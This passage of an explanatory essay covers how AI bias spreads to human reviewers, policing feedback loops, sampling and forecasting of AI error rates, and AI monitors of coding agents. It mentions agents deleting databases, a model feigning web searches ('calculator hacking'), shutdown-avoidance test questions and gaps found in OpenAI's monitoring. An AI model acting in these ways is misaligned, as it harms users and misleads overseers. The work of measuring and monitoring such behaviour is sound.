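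Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. The samples with equal numbers of cells support the second explanation, because carelessness alone would not push answers towards the AI's side. However, the unassisted phase directly followed the assisted one, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would last until the next day. The participants were students and online volunteers, and no patient depended on their answers.

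### Small tilts that grow

In those experiments, the researchers gave the AI its bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started with a bias people already had. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI model trained on their 5,000 answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

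A new group of 50 people then worked with this model. Beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. In each of 300 rounds, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change theirs. Their first answers rose from 51% "more sad" in the first block of rounds to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias toward "more sad" rather than copying it.

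The model enlarged the bias because training rewarded it for matching people's answers, and those answers were noisy. Suppose people answered "more sad" 53% of the time regardless of the faces. A model that also answered "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match them on 50.2% of the sets (0.53² + 0.47²), while a model that always answered "more sad" would match them on 53%. Training therefore favours always giving the more common answer. A model that Glickman and Sharot trained on random answers with this bias did answer "more sad" every time, while the bias of one trained on accurate answers with the same bias stayed at three percentage points. Inconsistent human decisions are thus riskier to train on than consistent ones, even if both are equally biased.

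People who learned from other people's answers did not enlarge the bias, and those who then worked with these people's answers barely changed. When the model was presented as another person, participants reached only 55% by the last block. Both the AI's more biased answers and its reputation seem to have contributed.

The experiment ran the loop only once and did not retrain the model on the new group's answers, so it doesn't show how far the bias would eventually grow. Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of line-ups, up from 32% beforehand. There was no such rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

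### Hiring with a biased adviser

People who judge a face for half a second have little time to reason. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave participants up to four minutes with written applications. In each scenario, participants chose three of five male candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The analysis covered 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios.

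Without advice, participants choosing for well-paid jobs favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. A simulated AI then recommended candidates with varying degrees of bias:

| AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

The researchers took the 74% from tests of three real language models and reversed it to get the 26%. Participants resisted the bias only when it was total, and then only slightly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended none.

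The study deliberately used candidates who were about equally qualified, which probably increased the AI's influence. A participant with no other reason to prefer one candidate might sensibly let the AI break the tie. The study therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice. But a tie-breaker that usually favours the same group is still biased, and employers often have more suitable applicants than interview slots.

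Most of these participants had little or no experience of hiring. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals instead. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

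About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to rely on a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". It is roughly the opposite of automation bias.

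Professionals without an AI favoured women. Those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the fair AI didn't stop them from favouring the people they already preferred.

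### What remains of an independent check

Reviewers who often overrule an AI can still pass on its bias. Suppose an AI favours the man in 100,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time. They overrule it 45,000 times, which would look like vigorous oversight in a log, yet they still choose 10,000 more men than women. Overruling removes a bias only if reviewers do it more often in the cases where the bias affected the AI's recommendation.

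A reviewer who follows the AI adds much less protection than you would expect from their skill. In the second tissue experiment, people misjudged 6% of the critical samples when they worked alone. When they could see the AI's label, they let through 35% of its errors, instead of the 6% they would have let through if they had judged as well as they did alone.

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer doesn't stop the drift toward an AI's bias that Glickman and Sharot found, because their participants also answered first. After seeing the refund agent ask customers with halting English for more proof in a few hundred cases, a clerk may come to doubt such customers' claims without prompting.

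A clerk who has absorbed the agent's bias would also be a poor judge of its error rate. If the shop tests the agent against the unaided decisions of such clerks, the test will miss the errors they share with the agent. People who have never worked with the agent would make a better comparison.

Asking the clerks whether the agent influences them won't reliably show whether it does, either. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both had changed their judgements equally.

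In follow-up interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends that organisations continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

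### How equal districts get unequal records

Records can preserve a bias even when everyone who uses them is careful and well-meaning. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime only where they go, and what they find goes back into the records.

Suppose that two districts, North and South, have the same crime rate, and that a patrol in either has a 10% chance of finding an incident. By luck, the records start with 12 incidents in North and 8 in South. The police make 100 patrols a month. On average, the records after a year depend on how they divide those patrols:

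| Division of the 100 patrols | North's records | South's records | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 132 | 8 | 94% |
| 80 to the district with more records, 20 to the other | 108 | 32 | 77% |
| In proportion to the records | 84 | 56 | 60% |
| Equally | 72 | 68 | 51% |

With the 80–20 division, the patrols find 8 incidents a month in North and 2 in South, so a gap of 4 incidents grows to 76. Someone who sees only the totals would conclude that North has more than three times as much crime as South.

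Dividing patrols in proportion to the records never corrects the chance imbalance in the initial records. On average, North keeps its 60% share, though chance can move it either way, and the growing number of records makes that share look better established. Ensign and colleagues show that, with equal crime rates, the long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If each district starts with one incident, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

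Even a slight difference in the true rates makes the outcome more extreme. When patrols find incidents 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, dividing patrols proportionally eventually sends practically all of them to the second district, which has only about 52% of the crime.

### What breaks the loop

Dividing patrols equally or at random breaks the loop, because the records no longer determine where officers look. The initial difference of four incidents remains, but it matters less each month.

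If the police want to keep sending more patrols to some places, they can instead count incidents per patrol. After a year of the 80–20 division, 960 patrols in North have found 96 new incidents and 240 patrols in South have found 24, a rate of 10% in both districts. This works only if every district gets some patrols, because no rate can be calculated for a district without any. Ensign and colleagues likewise propose correcting the data before it reaches the software, so that a police force need not change the software.

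Reports from residents also weaken the loop, since they don't depend on where the police are, but they don't remove it. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the district with the 11% rate ends up with about 54% of the patrols, close to its 52% of the crime, if the software gives reports and officers' discoveries equal weight. It ends up with about 62% if discoveries have nine times the weight of reports.

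All of these results assume that officers and residents record crime accurately. If officers write up minor offences in North that they ignore in South, the rate of incidents per patrol will also be wrong, and neither equal patrols nor a better calculation will correct it.

The same thing can happen at the kitchen shop. Suppose 10% of claims contain an inconsistency that extra proof would reveal, regardless of who writes them. The agent asks for proof in 80% of claims written in halting English and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 claims of each type, it records 80 inconsistencies in the first group and 20 in the second. A manager could easily conclude from these records that customers with halting English are four times as likely to make a false claim, and a later model trained on them could learn the same pattern. Dividing the inconsistencies by the number of checks gives 10% for both groups,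 but the shop can do this only if it also records the checks that found nothing.

### When one agent reads another's output

An agent's output can influence the next decision within seconds. Suppose the refund agent, judging a claim about a blender from a blurry photograph, notes that the customer's account is "not fully convincing". A second agent reads the note when deciding whether the customer may pay by invoice. It sees the conclusion but not the photograph, so it treats a doubtful judgement about one claim as a fact about the customer.

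None of the studies described here measured how often this happens. The second agent could look at the photograph itself, but if it runs on the same model, it will probably reach the same conclusion. Using a different model may help less than expected. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging their forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. As with the multiple-choice tests, some of the correlation probably arises because the questions were hard, not because the models share a bias.

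### Forecasters who showed no sign of it

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for this, a model forecast 10 percentage points above the community's was associated with a rise of only 0.2 points in the community's forecast. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.7, so there was no clear sign that the errors had spread.

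This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. ChatGPT had been available for just over two months by February 2023, and the models in the study were released later, so no forecaster could have consulted them at the time.

The study also found that people and models tended to make errors on the same topics before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is tentative because it covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned these errors from human writing. So agreement between a clerk and a biased agent doesn't prove that the agent influenced the clerk. The experiments with control groups are stronger evidence of influence.

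Metaculus forecasters also differ from most people who review an AI's decisions. They are experienced and eventually learn whether they were right, and as a group they were more accurate than any of the three models. The community forecast is a kind of median, so a few people copying an AI would hardly change it. Transmission is probably much stronger where reviewers see many recommendations that lean the same way, have little other evidence and never find out how a case ended. For example, a clerk who refuses an honest refund claim usually doesn't learn that it was honest.

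Warning people about AI errors may reduce how much bias they inherit. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the tissue task with 175 students. Some were told in advance that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest were told neither. While the AI was advising them, the first group misjudged 13% of the critical samples, the second 20% and the third 29%. After the AI was removed, the figures were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

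In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the inherited bias. In a third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. In the first experiment, the students who received no figures followed the AI's bad advice most often, although they afterwards estimated its error rate more accurately than either of the other groups, at 22%.

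## What can be learned from reviewing a sample

A company can estimate how often its agents are wrong by reviewing a random sample of their decisions. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent makes a million refund decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If clerks review 10,000 decisions chosen at random, they will find about 100 wrong ones. The number varies by chance, but in about 95% of such samples, the share of wrong decisions is between 0.8% and 1.2%.

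For a fault rate p and n reviewed cases, the margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 10,000 reviews measure the error rate about as well for ten million decisions as for one million. At two and a half minutes per review, one clerk would need about 69 working days to review the sample and about 69,000 to review all ten million decisions.

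The selection has to be random. If clerks chose the cases that looked quickest to read, long and complicated ones would be missing from the estimate.

### What a clean sample rules out

Rare faults are harder to measure. If a share p of all decisions is bad, a randomly chosen decision is good with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one bad decision is therefore:

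1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 3,000 reviews out of ten million decisions, this gives:

| Fault rate | Bad decisions in 10 million | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 3% |

If the clerks find nothing wrong, they can use the same formula to estimate how high the fault rate could still be. A clean sample has a 1-in-20 chance when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this *rule of three*, if n randomly sampled cases are all clean, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications.

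If 3,000 reviews find no bad decisions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 bad decisions in ten million. The true number may be much lower, or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when drug-safety staff use the rule to assign frequencies, it can make side effects that never appeared in trials look more common than they are. Lowering the limit to ten bad decisions in ten million would take three million reviews that find none.

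The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad decision they see. If they notice only a share q of them, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 3/n to 3/(nq). With a sample of 3,000 cases, reviewers who did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, could rule out only fault rates above about 0.7%. Sampling does make careful review practical, since 3,000 cases at four minutes each take 200 hours.

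Sampling offers very little protection against a fault that happens once. If an agent deletes a customer database and the company reviews a random 1% of actions, the sample misses the deletion 99 times in 100. Agents would have to make about 300 such deletions before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still see it only after it had happened.

### Dividing the reviews by risk

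A company can often learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some kinds of cases more heavily. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) illustrates the gain from sampling each group separately with an opinion poll of 200 people. A policy has 5% support among nine-tenths of the population and 50% support among the rest. A simple random sample estimates overall support with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Taking exactly 20 people from the smaller group reduces the margin to 3.6 points, because chance no longer determines how many of its members are in the poll. Taking 40 reduces it to 3.4, because opinion in that group is harder to estimate. The pollster then has to give the smaller group one-tenth of the weight in the total,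 to match its share of the population.

The same weighting works when every case has its own chance of selection. A reviewed case that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 cases. More generally, each bad case found in the review counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, and the sum estimates the total number of bad cases.

Take the company whose agents perform 500,000 actions a day, 4,000 of them irreversible. It reviews all the irreversible actions before they run. It also samples 1,000 of the 50,000 actions that make reversible changes and 1,000 of the 446,000 that only read information. Suppose the reviewers find 62 bad actions:

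| Type of action | Actions | Reviewed | Bad actions found | Weight | Estimated bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Reversible change | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Reading only | 446,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 446 | 892 |
| Total | 500,000 | 6,000 | 62 | | 1,932 |

The estimated fault rate is 1,932 out of 500,000, or about 0.39%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 62 bad actions in 6,000 reviews, or about 1%.

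The margin of error on the total is about 1,300 either way. Most of it comes from the actions that only read information, where one more bad action in the sample would have added 446 to the estimate. A simple random sample of 6,000 would have cut the margin to about 800, but the company accepts less precision so that it can stop mistakes it can't undo. The simple random sample would have included only 1 in 83 of the irreversible actions, and so would probably have missed all 40 of the bad ones.

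Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a finer version of this method to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how a model gives each item a risk score, and riskier or more widely viewed items get a higher chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The score affects only the selection, and the weights correct for it, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The correction works only if every item has some chance of selection. If the shop never sampled refunds under $20, it could not use weights to estimate how many of those were wrong.

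### Actions from the same transcript

Reviewers learn less from 50 actions in one transcript than from 50 actions in different transcripts. Once the refund agent has picked the wrong Novak, the payment, the flag and the email are all wrong for the same reason. If reviewers read m actions from each transcript, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same transcript, then n actions carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

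n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose that a company reviews 3,000 actions by reading 60 transcripts of 50 actions each. If the correlation between actions in the same transcript is only 0.1, the sample provides as much information as about 508 independent actions. If reviewers find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is then roughly 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent actions.

Picking one action from each of 3,000 transcripts would avoid the problem, but a reviewer often has to read the earlier actions to judge the later one. Treating the transcript as the unit is simpler. If 60 transcripts are clean, then by the rule of three, up to 5% of all transcripts could still contain a fault.

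Estimates from different days can also be correlated, because the same topics and labelling habits carry over. By the formula Dobi and colleagues use, if the estimates for any two days of a week have a correlation of 0.3, the seven days together provide only as much information as two and a half independent days.

### Random and targeted selection

If the only aim is to find faults, reviewers should look where they expect them. Working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) compared ways of choosing tax returns to audit in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited in detail, so they knew what an audit of each would find. In a simulation, each method chose 600 returns a year and then estimated the average underpayment across all the returns.

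| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Audits finding under $200 | Average bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 9% |
| At random, with higher chances for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31% |

Targeted audits found more than three times as much money as randomly selected ones, and fewer of them were pointless. But the estimate came from a model trained mostly on returns it had predicted would be bad, and it was off by 16.4% on average. Weighted random selection found nearly as much money as targeting, and its estimate had almost no average bias.

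However, its estimates varied much more between runs, so a single estimate could be further from the truth than the biased one. Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased methods unacceptable for many public agencies. An agency can reduce random variation by auditing more returns or averaging several years, but a persistent bias remains in the average.

Random selection can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, partly to discover new kinds of underpayment. It also trains one of its main systems for choosing which returns to audit on these random audits alone, which avoids the kind of feedback loop that predictive policing can create.

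If the kitchen shop reviewed only large refunds and complaints, it would probably never notice that its agent asks customers with halting English for more proof. A random sample would include some of these customers' requests, though the shop would need a larger sample to confirm that the agent treats the two groups differently. Reviewers would also spend most of their time on decisions with nothing wrong, and would read the private messages of customers who gave no reason for suspicion.

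### How platforms estimate what they miss

Large social media platforms have used random samples for years to check systems that make far more decisions than people can read. Facebook (2021) preferred to rely on *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, over its "proactive rate". The proactive rate was the share of removed hate speech that Facebook's own systems had found before any user reported it. It had passed 97%, but it did not count the hate speech that Facebook had missed.

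Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that contain violating content. Reviewers label the content in a sample of views as violating or acceptable. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. For some kinds of violation, the company samples more heavily where they are more likely. It publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit if violations are too rare to measure. The estimates exclude private messages.

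Counting views instead of posts gives more weight to content that more people see. Someone overseeing AI agents that handle refunds could similarly weight each wrong decision by the money involved.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to world events. Over the same period, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that found content its other systems had missed.

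YouTube publishes a similar figure, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, this share fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Barnett, whose assessment Google commissioned, says YouTube divided views into five strata, four by risk score and one for videos without a score, and had people review thousands of sampled views a day.

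These rates are so low that even a large daily sample is imprecise. In Barnett's worked example, a sample of 4,000 views a day measures a true rate of 0.2% with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, or half the rate. Averaging over 91 days reduces the margin to about 0.01 points, which matches what YouTube published for early 2021. A change that lasted only a day or two could easily go unnoticed.

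Published rates can also change when the content doesn't. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It also says that Meta's next reports will use AI in measuring prevalence, so part of the change by mid-2026 may come from the new method. At YouTube, a stricter policy on gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Pinterest relabels some old samples under its new rules so that it can compare old and new rates on the same basis.

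Barnett points out that sampling measures the size of a problem but can't identify the bad cases outside the sample. If the company with 500,000 daily actions estimates that 1,932 are bad, it has still found only 62 of them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour before release

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how often it will misbehave, but they have no real decisions to sample yet. A test with a few thousand prompts can easily miss a behaviour that will appear among billions.

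Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. But because a model's answers vary, a prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful answer, they calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. Otherwise, they ask the model the same thing many times. Their forecast then takes three steps:

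1. They take the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. They plot each score against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. The highest of 1,000 prompts counts as 1 in 1,000, the next as 2 in 1,000, and so on.
3. They fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts, such as the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt has a 1 in a million chance of causing harm when there are 100 prompts, and a 1 in 10,000 chance when there are 1,000. The line then predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw no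 harmful answers in testing could still expect some in use.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using prompts written to extract harmful information. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, the result was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the share within a factor of ten was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

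Forecasts were more accurate when they predicted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, even when no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option. But answering a multiple-choice question is much simpler than acting through tools over a long transcript.

An estimate that is off by a factor of ten may be good enough to tell whether a behaviour will appear a few times or a few million times, but it is less useful for deciding whether a fault rate is below a legal limit. The largest deployment in the experiments was less than 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far, but they haven't shown that it does.

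Measuring a very small probability by asking the same question repeatedly takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a method that needed between a tenth and a twentieth as many. They sampled from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration, just as sampled refunds can be weighted by their chance of selection. They also found that an innocent rewording of a question can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

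### When use changes after release

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts resemble the prompts people will send after release. OpenAI tried to make test prompts as realistic as possible by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in real use, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in all.

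Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

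Differences between the simulated software and the real system caused most of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the releases came only months apart and offered similar features. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show what would happen if a new model came with new tools or attracted a new kind of use. They also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, since the chance of seeing it is about 10% by the detection formula.

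A change in a model's users can make an old estimate of its error rate useless, even if the model's dispositions stay the same. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 20% of claims written in halting English and makes no other mistakes. If these claims are 1% of the total, the overall error rate is 0.2%. If the shop then starts selling abroad and their share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 6%.

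A shop that had measured the error rate for each type of claim could have predicted this by applying those rates to the new mix of customers. But a simple random sample of 3,000 claims would have contained only about 30 in halting English, with about six wrong refusals among them. That is enough to suggest a problem but not to measure it well, and the shop would first have had to think of sorting the claims by language.

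## Using AI monitors to read everything

If a company checks a random 1% of an AI system's actions, it has a 99% chance of missing a single deleted database. To find it reliably, the company has to check every action, and only software is fast enough for that. A *monitor* is an AI model that reads another AI system's actions or transcripts and flags problems. Unlike people, it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands did as well late in a session as at the start. But a monitor can still miss problems in the cases it reads, and when it reads millions, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce more alerts than people have time to check.

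### From a transcript to an alert

Suppose the kitchen shop adds a monitor to its refund agent. The software sends the monitor each transcript, a list of problems to look for and a scale for rating how serious they are. The monitor returns a score and a short explanation. If the score is above a threshold the shop has chosen, the case goes to a clerk. In the Novak case, the transcript contains both search results and both email addresses, so the monitor could report the mismatch. It could rate the mismatch as serious because the agent sent one customer's home address to another.

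A monitor can use only what the software sends it. If it received only the final email, the refund would look fine. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents receives everything the agent saw and did, including its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

The same threshold can have different effects with different monitors. *All Monitoring Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a test in which several models scored 2,904 transcripts. Researchers had inserted failures into coding sessions, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to give more severe scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus were more cautious. If the shop replaced its monitor, the number of alerts could jump even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The shop would then need a new threshold, preferably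 chosen by comparing the new scores with people's judgements of the same cases.

A monitor that reads an action before it runs can block it, while one that reads the transcript later can only report what happened. OpenAI uses both kinds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the first kind for Codex. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action in place of the user.

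In one example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent examined the other 720 and approved 713. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

The proportions depend on the work and the settings, and they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The 9,280 unreviewed actions are safe only from the harms that the sandbox prevents. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files elsewhere on a computer, but it can't check whether the agent's work is correct.

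### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's other monitor reads whole transcripts. In March 2026, the company reported that this monitor covered 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It rated the severity of any problem it found, and the system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. That is quick for a review, but an agent that takes seconds per action can do a great deal in that time.

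Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, and none led to the highest-level alert. That is about 11 moderate alerts per working day, so one person working six hours a day could spend 33 minutes on each. If the total was 20 million transcripts, 1 in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, and OpenAI would have needed about 600 people to read them all at a minute each in the same period.

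These figures show that a company can reduce an enormous volume of work to a number of cases that people can handle, but not how many problems the monitor missed. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with other cases, but employees report only what they notice. Likewise, the absence of alerts at the highest level means only that the monitor detected nothing that serious.

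The uncovered 0.1%, which would be about 20,000 transcripts out of 20 million, came mainly from custom or local set-ups. They are not a random sample, so the company can't assume they resemble the rest.

By October 2026, the system had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

1. activation probes
2. a model-based reviewer
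3. an investigative agent
4. an automated investigation

A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. A company can first run the check that needs the least compute on everything, then use more compute on the few cases that look suspicious. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of outside testing found gaps in the system as it stood in July.

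### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents make 10 million decisions, and 100 of them are seriously wrong. A monitor catches 95% of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It produces 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is correct.

This is the *base-rate problem*. Let p be the share of decisions that are bad, s the share of bad decisions that the monitor catches, and f the share of good decisions that it wrongly flags. Then:

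share of alerts that are correct = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Here p is 0.00001, so 0.94% of the monitor's alerts are correct. If 1% of the decisions were bad, the same monitor would produce 95,000 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 91% would be correct. Testing a monitor on transcripts in which misbehaviour is common can therefore make its alerts look much more trustworthy than they will be in use.

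A clerk who spent two and a half minutes on each of the 10,095 alerts would need about 70 working days to check them all. The clerk would be looking for something that appears in less than 1% of cases, and people are most likely to miss things that are this rare. After a few hundred false alarms, the clerk would be as tempted to close alerts without reading them as people are to approve prompts that way.

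Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor misses more bad decisions. To have as many false alarms as correct ones while still catching the same 95 bad decisions, the company would need a monitor that flagged only about 1 in 100,000 good decisions.

### What a second stage changes

The company can instead have a more careful monitor check the first one's alerts. Suppose this second monitor confirms 90% of the correct alerts and only 2% of the false ones:

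| | Bad decisions | Good decisions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second monitor | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

People now have 286 cases to check, which takes only about 48 hours even at ten minutes each. Nearly one case in three is a real problem, so reviewers have more reason to pay attention.

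Using two stages also saves money on computing. If the first monitor costs one cent per decision and the second costs a dollar, the first stage costs $100,000 and the second about $10,000. Having the second monitor read everything would cost $10 million.

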